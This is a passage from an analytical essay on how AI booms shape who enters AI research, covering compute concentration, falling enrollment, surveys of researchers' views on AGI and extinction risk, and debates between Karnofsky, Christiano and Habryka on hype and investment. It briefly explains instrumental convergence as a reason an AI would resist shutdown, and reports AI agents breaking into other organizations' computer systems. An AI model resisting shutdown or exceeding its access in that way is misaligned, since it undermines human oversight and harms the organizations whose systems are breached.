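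Kaplan's account makes talent look more valuable because people have to find better algorithms, but it doesn't show that the field needed so many people. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities produced one on their own. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together accounted for 42. Universities wrote about two-thirds of AI papers. Companies take ideas from those papers, but outsiders can't tell how many because companies no longer describe their methods in detail.

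Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. A recruit without access to many chips can therefore contribute much less than one with access. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) compared university professors to a small-town shopkeeper when Walmart opens next door. Ten years earlier, according to the paper, anyone with a good desktop computer could compete with the best in the field. By 2023, OpenAI had used 720 graphics processors for nine days in a single experiment, training a program to make a diamond pickaxe in the video game Minecraft, at a cost of a few hundred thousand dollars.

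Their advice to colleagues included studying small models, choosing subjects that companies ignore and trying things that shouldn't work in theory, as the pioneers of neural networks once did. If enough people follow it, companies' wealth could protect the variety of ideas by pushing academics away from the most popular approach. However, large conferences are less likely to accept papers on unusual subjects.

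Spending on computing has thus made recruits more productive at the companies that can afford it, but has left many others with only a minor role in the field. The number of people who could test an idea on a leading model probably grew much more slowly than conference attendance.

### Recruits whom success puts off

Togelius and Yannakakis also reported that junior researchers were asking whether to pursue a career in AI or become plumbers. By 2026 many students seemed to have similar doubts. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, published by Business Standard in October, reported that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science at American universities dropped by more than 12% that fall. The decline was speeding up, since the drop over two years was 18%. Graduate enrollment fell by 27% over the same two years, while undergraduate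 enrollment in all subjects rose slightly.

After the collapse of the 1980s, people avoided AI because its products had disappointed them. Students are now turning away even though the products are succeeding, apparently because they expect the products to do the jobs they would have trained for. They have some reason to expect this, since Stanford HAI reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024.

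AI may not be the only cause, especially for graduate programs, which depend heavily on students from abroad. According to the same report, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 80% in one year, and fear of automation is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. Some of the missing graduate students may be studying in other countries, in which case the field has not lost them.

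The effect on research will take years to appear. Someone who would have started a computer science degree in 2026 might have finished a doctorate in the mid-2030s. Conferences are still growing because the people who attend them chose their subject earlier, so attendance is a poor guide to how attractive the field is to teenagers today.

Success in AI can also discourage people in neighboring fields. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, when AI was solving famous open problems. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and those who reported a lower chance of staying may still stay. But AI has long recruited from mathematics,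 and if these people do leave, some will probably go to work for AI companies.

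## Recruits who dismiss general AI or its risks

People who complain about the newcomers an AI boom attracts often mix up three charges: that newcomers lack technical training, that they reject general AI as a goal, and that they dismiss concern about its dangers. The thinly trained company staff of the 1980s and the unsure reviewers at recent conferences are evidence only for the first charge. Training doesn't determine someone's view of general AI, since a first-year student may be determined to build it and a professor with thirty years' experience may think the idea absurd.

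People can also reject the goal of building AGI because they take its dangers seriously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) asked AI experts when the world should build AGI, with answers ranging from "never" to "as fast as possible". Those who chose "never" mostly disagreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. They averaged 1.8 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.4 for those who wanted AGI soon.

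A recruit's opinion of general AI probably also matters less to progress than it once did. In the 1990s, someone who thought general AI was a fantasy would most likely have worked on something narrow. Today that person might take a job making language models faster or more accurate, and so advance general methods even if they still thought general AI was a fantasy.

### Rejecting the goal

Some of the people who reject general AI as a goal know the field very well. Sixteen researchers from universities, research institutes and companies, including Google, wrote *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) and presented it at one of the largest machine-learning conferences. They argue that aiming for general AI makes the field worse at choosing what to work on, though they don't argue that general AI is impossible.

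"Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research" describes six obstacles it calls traps. These include using the term AGI as though people agreed on its meaning, when they don't. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while press reports say that its agreement with Microsoft required systems able to generate $100 billion in profits. A vague aim also weakens experiments, because a team that hasn't specified what would count as failure can interpret almost any result as success. Definitions that look purely technical also contain judgments about which abilities are worth having.

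The other traps concern who sets the field's goals and why. Luck and money can steer researchers, as when companies invested heavily in expert systems while neural networks were neglected. Developers can point to a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for and how to test it. Pursuing AGI also takes so much computing that a few rich companies end up setting the goals, with little input from other disciplines or from the people their systems affect.

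Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that the field pursue many specific goals, let more kinds of people choose them, and spread computing power more evenly among those goals. They admit they can't rule out that a better definition of AGI would remove the traps. But they point out that people often embrace AGI because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully researchers define them.

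They say that talk of AGI makes each problem worse, but they don't measure by how much, and several of their examples come from narrow AI. Software that labeled photographs of Black people as gorillas had nothing to do with AGI, and researchers also chase high scores on narrow tests. The expert-systems boom narrowed the field when most of the money was going into specialized products. Giving up AGI as a goal might therefore leave the field just as dependent on fashion and money.

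Established researchers share some of these doubts. In 2025, AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research reported a survey with 475 respondents. When asked to choose, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI, but someone can doubt that method and still very much want general AI, as Chollet does.

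Experts who doubt AI's abilities can still be wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. About a year after the survey, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

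A visible success can also make researchers less dismissive of general AI. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. In the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT came out, the date was 2047. The 2023 survey had different respondents, drawn from more conferences, but that alone can't easily explain a shift of 13 years in one year.

### Surveys of researchers' views on risk

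The 2023 survey is also the best-documented source on what AI researchers think about AI's dangers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, sent it to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts, 2,778 people responded out of 18,459 with working email addresses, or 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results.

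Asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", 1,321 respondents gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean pulled up by a minority who gave very large numbers (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). In answer to another question, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% is hardly dismissing it, but half of the answers to the first question were 5% or lower, and many people may have meant "very unlikely".

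The survey's 15% response rate could have biased the results if worried people were more likely to answer. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, gives several reasons to think this bias was small. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents were paid. About 95% of those who started the survey reached the last page, so few people quit when they saw questions about extinction. Researchers who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

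Grace contrasts this with a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had 53% more respondents (about 4,250) but a response rate of only 4%. A low response rate makes bias harder to rule out, though it doesn't prove that a sample is biased. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results as of October 2025.

Field's much smaller survey was emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, and 111 responded (about 10%). Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that supported the study. Respondents rated nine statements, and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. These answers are compatible, since someone can think that others exaggerate a risk and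 still want it studied.

Field also tested whether respondents knew two ideas from safety research. Instrumental convergence means that AI systems with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things. For example, a system can't achieve most goals once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, 63% of respondents had never heard the term or had only heard of it, compared with 58% for scalable oversight. According to Field's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the results section gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well.

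Most respondents didn't know the name for the theory that predicts advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, but 51% agreed that they will.

Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. People familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the first group had at most about 25 members, so 15% is three or four people.

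The safety researchers probably account for part of the pattern, because they know the terms and worry about the risks. Their average scores are all exact multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Finding the dangers plausible could also lead people to learn the terms, rather than the reverse, because it gives them more reason to read about the dangers.

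Field's experiment doesn't settle this. Participants read one of four short passages on AI, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story. Views moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish any effect. Longer study might do more than a few minutes' reading. But in the AI Impacts result, people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which makes it unlikely that ignorance explains most skepticism.

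### Newcomers compared with earlier entrants

To test whether booms attract dismissive people, a survey would have to compare those who entered AI after a visible success with those already there. Field recorded years of experience, with a median of about five among academics, but broke down views only by occupation. AI Impacts compared people by sex, where they had studied, whether they worked in industry, and how much they had thought about the topic. None of these comparisons separates newcomers from earlier entrants.

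The AI Impacts surveys do allow a rough indirect test. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Attendance at NeurIPS roughly quadrupled between 2015 and 2022, so if the number of authors grew as fast, about three-quarters of those in the 2023 survey were newcomers. Because the median was 5%, at most half of all respondents answered below 5%. Even if all of them were newcomers, about a third of the newcomers must have answered 5% or more.

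Newcomers could therefore be noticeably more dismissive than their predecessors, but dismissal can't be nearly universal among them. This conclusion assumes that newcomers and veterans were equally willing to take part. Some veterans may also have grown more worried over the same years, which would hide a difference between the two groups.

Leading researchers disagree about risk as well. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 of them from universities and the main AI companies. They were divided on whether AI systems that improve AI could cause a runaway increase in capabilities, and on how dangerous this would be. They were chosen for their expertise, so inexperience can't explain their disagreement.

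Some successes have drawn people toward safety research. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, turned to it after ChatGPT came out, and in 2023 he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. In his case, ChatGPT redirected an already famous researcher rather than recruiting a new one. People who believe safety research is neglected would see that shift as a benefit.

Jacob Coxon is closer to a newcomer, having spent three years researching pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned in September 2026, aged 27, and warned publicly that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon started this work within about a year of ChatGPT's release, though this doesn't establish that ChatGPT was the reason. Unlike a dismissive recruit, Coxon worked on general methods and took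 the risks seriously during those three years.

Many others in the industry have expressed concern. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. These companies have grown so much since 2022 that many signatories probably joined after ChatGPT's release. But they chose to sign, so they aren't a representative sample of their colleagues.

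A later survey covered researchers who had not volunteered for a campaign. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of respondents wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Such a majority would be surprising if booms had filled the field with people who dismiss the dangers, unless the events of 2026 had changed many minds.

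### The case against attracting people and money

People who think general AI is coming too fast may not welcome more talent and funding, even if the indirect argument is correct. On their view, recruits who go into narrow products do the least harm. Capable recruits who want general AI and dismiss its risks do the most, though they would rank as the best if progress were the only measure.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, took roughly this position in early 2023. In *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), he advised AI companies to put out fewer "flashy demos" and breakthrough papers. He hoped awareness of the risks would rise over time, and he thought safety research, security and technical standards were all at a very early stage. He thought that if too much money arrived too quickly, many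 incautious companies would join the race before these were ready. He disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so his advice ran against his family's financial interest.

Some people objected that it was too late to avoid hype because AI was already getting so much attention. Karnofsky replied that the public moves on quickly, that many startling AI abilities were still to come, and that investment had plenty of room to grow.

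Others argued that publicity helps society understand what is coming. Karnofsky feared that it gives people a skewed picture, because the risks are subtle, while people can easily conclude that AI is powerful and that people like them should be the ones to build it. He also doubted that society could adapt to risks as they appeared, because he expected explosively fast change once AI became powerful enough.

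He had no complete answer to the objection that a careful company must recruit, raise money and stay close to the state of the art to have any influence. He called this a tightrope and accepted that such a company would sometimes have to impress people. His partial solution was to choose employees and investors who would support costly decisions, such as withholding a profitable but dangerous system. His advice implies that the type of recruit matters more than the number, but a fast-growing company may struggle to be so selective.

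Karnofsky also considered two arguments for building powerful AI sooner. One is that the balance of power between countries may shift so that a worse government leads. The other is that computing power keeps accumulating, so a late breakthrough could spread much more abruptly than an early one. He still preferred delay, mainly because he saw at least a 10% chance of AI transforming the world within ten years, which would leave little time to prepare. He called this preference his best guess and did not think the matter clear-cut.

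### How far ChatGPT moved investment forward

On Karnofsky's view, the harm a flashy product does depends on how much it speeds up AI development. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgments and which OpenAI and DeepMind had tested on Atari games. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, and some people concerned about AI risk thought Christiano's research had sped up dangerous progress. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work and guessed that his part in it had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

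Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, challenged this in the comments, estimating that ChatGPT was equivalent to $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable, because it had raised OpenAI's valuation and set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public didn't realize how good language models had become, and that people would soon have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought the useful measure was how much investment had been moved forward in time, and by how long.

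The two came closer to agreeing once Habryka explained that the $10 billion was part of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion invested in AI in 2023. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2–5%, and estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, and because he saw a small chance that the race between companies would matter enormously.

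If investment doubles every year, a permanent increase of 2% means that spending reaches each level about a week and a half early, and an increase of 5% means about three and a half weeks. The faster investment is already growing, the less time a given increase saves.

The result is very different if a product changes the growth rate. Suppose investment would have grown by 80% a year without ChatGPT and grew by 100% with it. After three years it would be about 37% higher than without ChatGPT, or 28 weeks ahead of schedule. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether ChatGPT raised investment once or made it grow faster for years. Christiano said he generally put more weight on fundamentals, such as how well the technology works, while Habryka thought more depended on chance events.

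Both men also worried about effects that a delay measured in weeks doesn't capture. Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than the timing. Habryka feared that drawing in Google and Microsoft would make regulation harder. Another commenter replied that big companies might welcome rules that hurt their smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs could make the public more supportive of regulation.

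### What happened after 2023

Karnofsky was right that investment had room to grow. By Stanford HAI's count, private investment more than doubled in 2025. This doesn't settle the argument between Christiano and Habryka, because nobody can tell how much of the growth ChatGPT caused and how much better models would have brought anyway. Total corporate investment was still falling in 2023, so if ChatGPT sped up growth across the industry, the effect took time to appear.

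Publicity has had both of the effects people predicted. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. But by then AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organizations' computer systems, and such incidents may have worried people more than any demonstration of what AI can do. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins", which is close to the conclusion Karnofsky expected people to draw.

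The evidence is mixed on whether a careful company can do good by succeeding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to moderate its pace, and people listened partly because Anthropic was one of the leaders. But *Pacing the Frontier* said that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. Its signatories included John Schulman, whose team at OpenAI had built ChatGPT, according to Christiano.

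Christiano now sees the danger as more urgent. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In 2023 he had reasoned that bringing progress forward by a week would do little harm, partly because people were doing so little work on reducing the risks in a typical week when he began his research. He also expected most of the useful safety work to happen once researchers had systems close to the dangerous ones. If they now have such systems, one to four weeks matter considerably more in 2026 than they did when OpenAI released ChatGPT.
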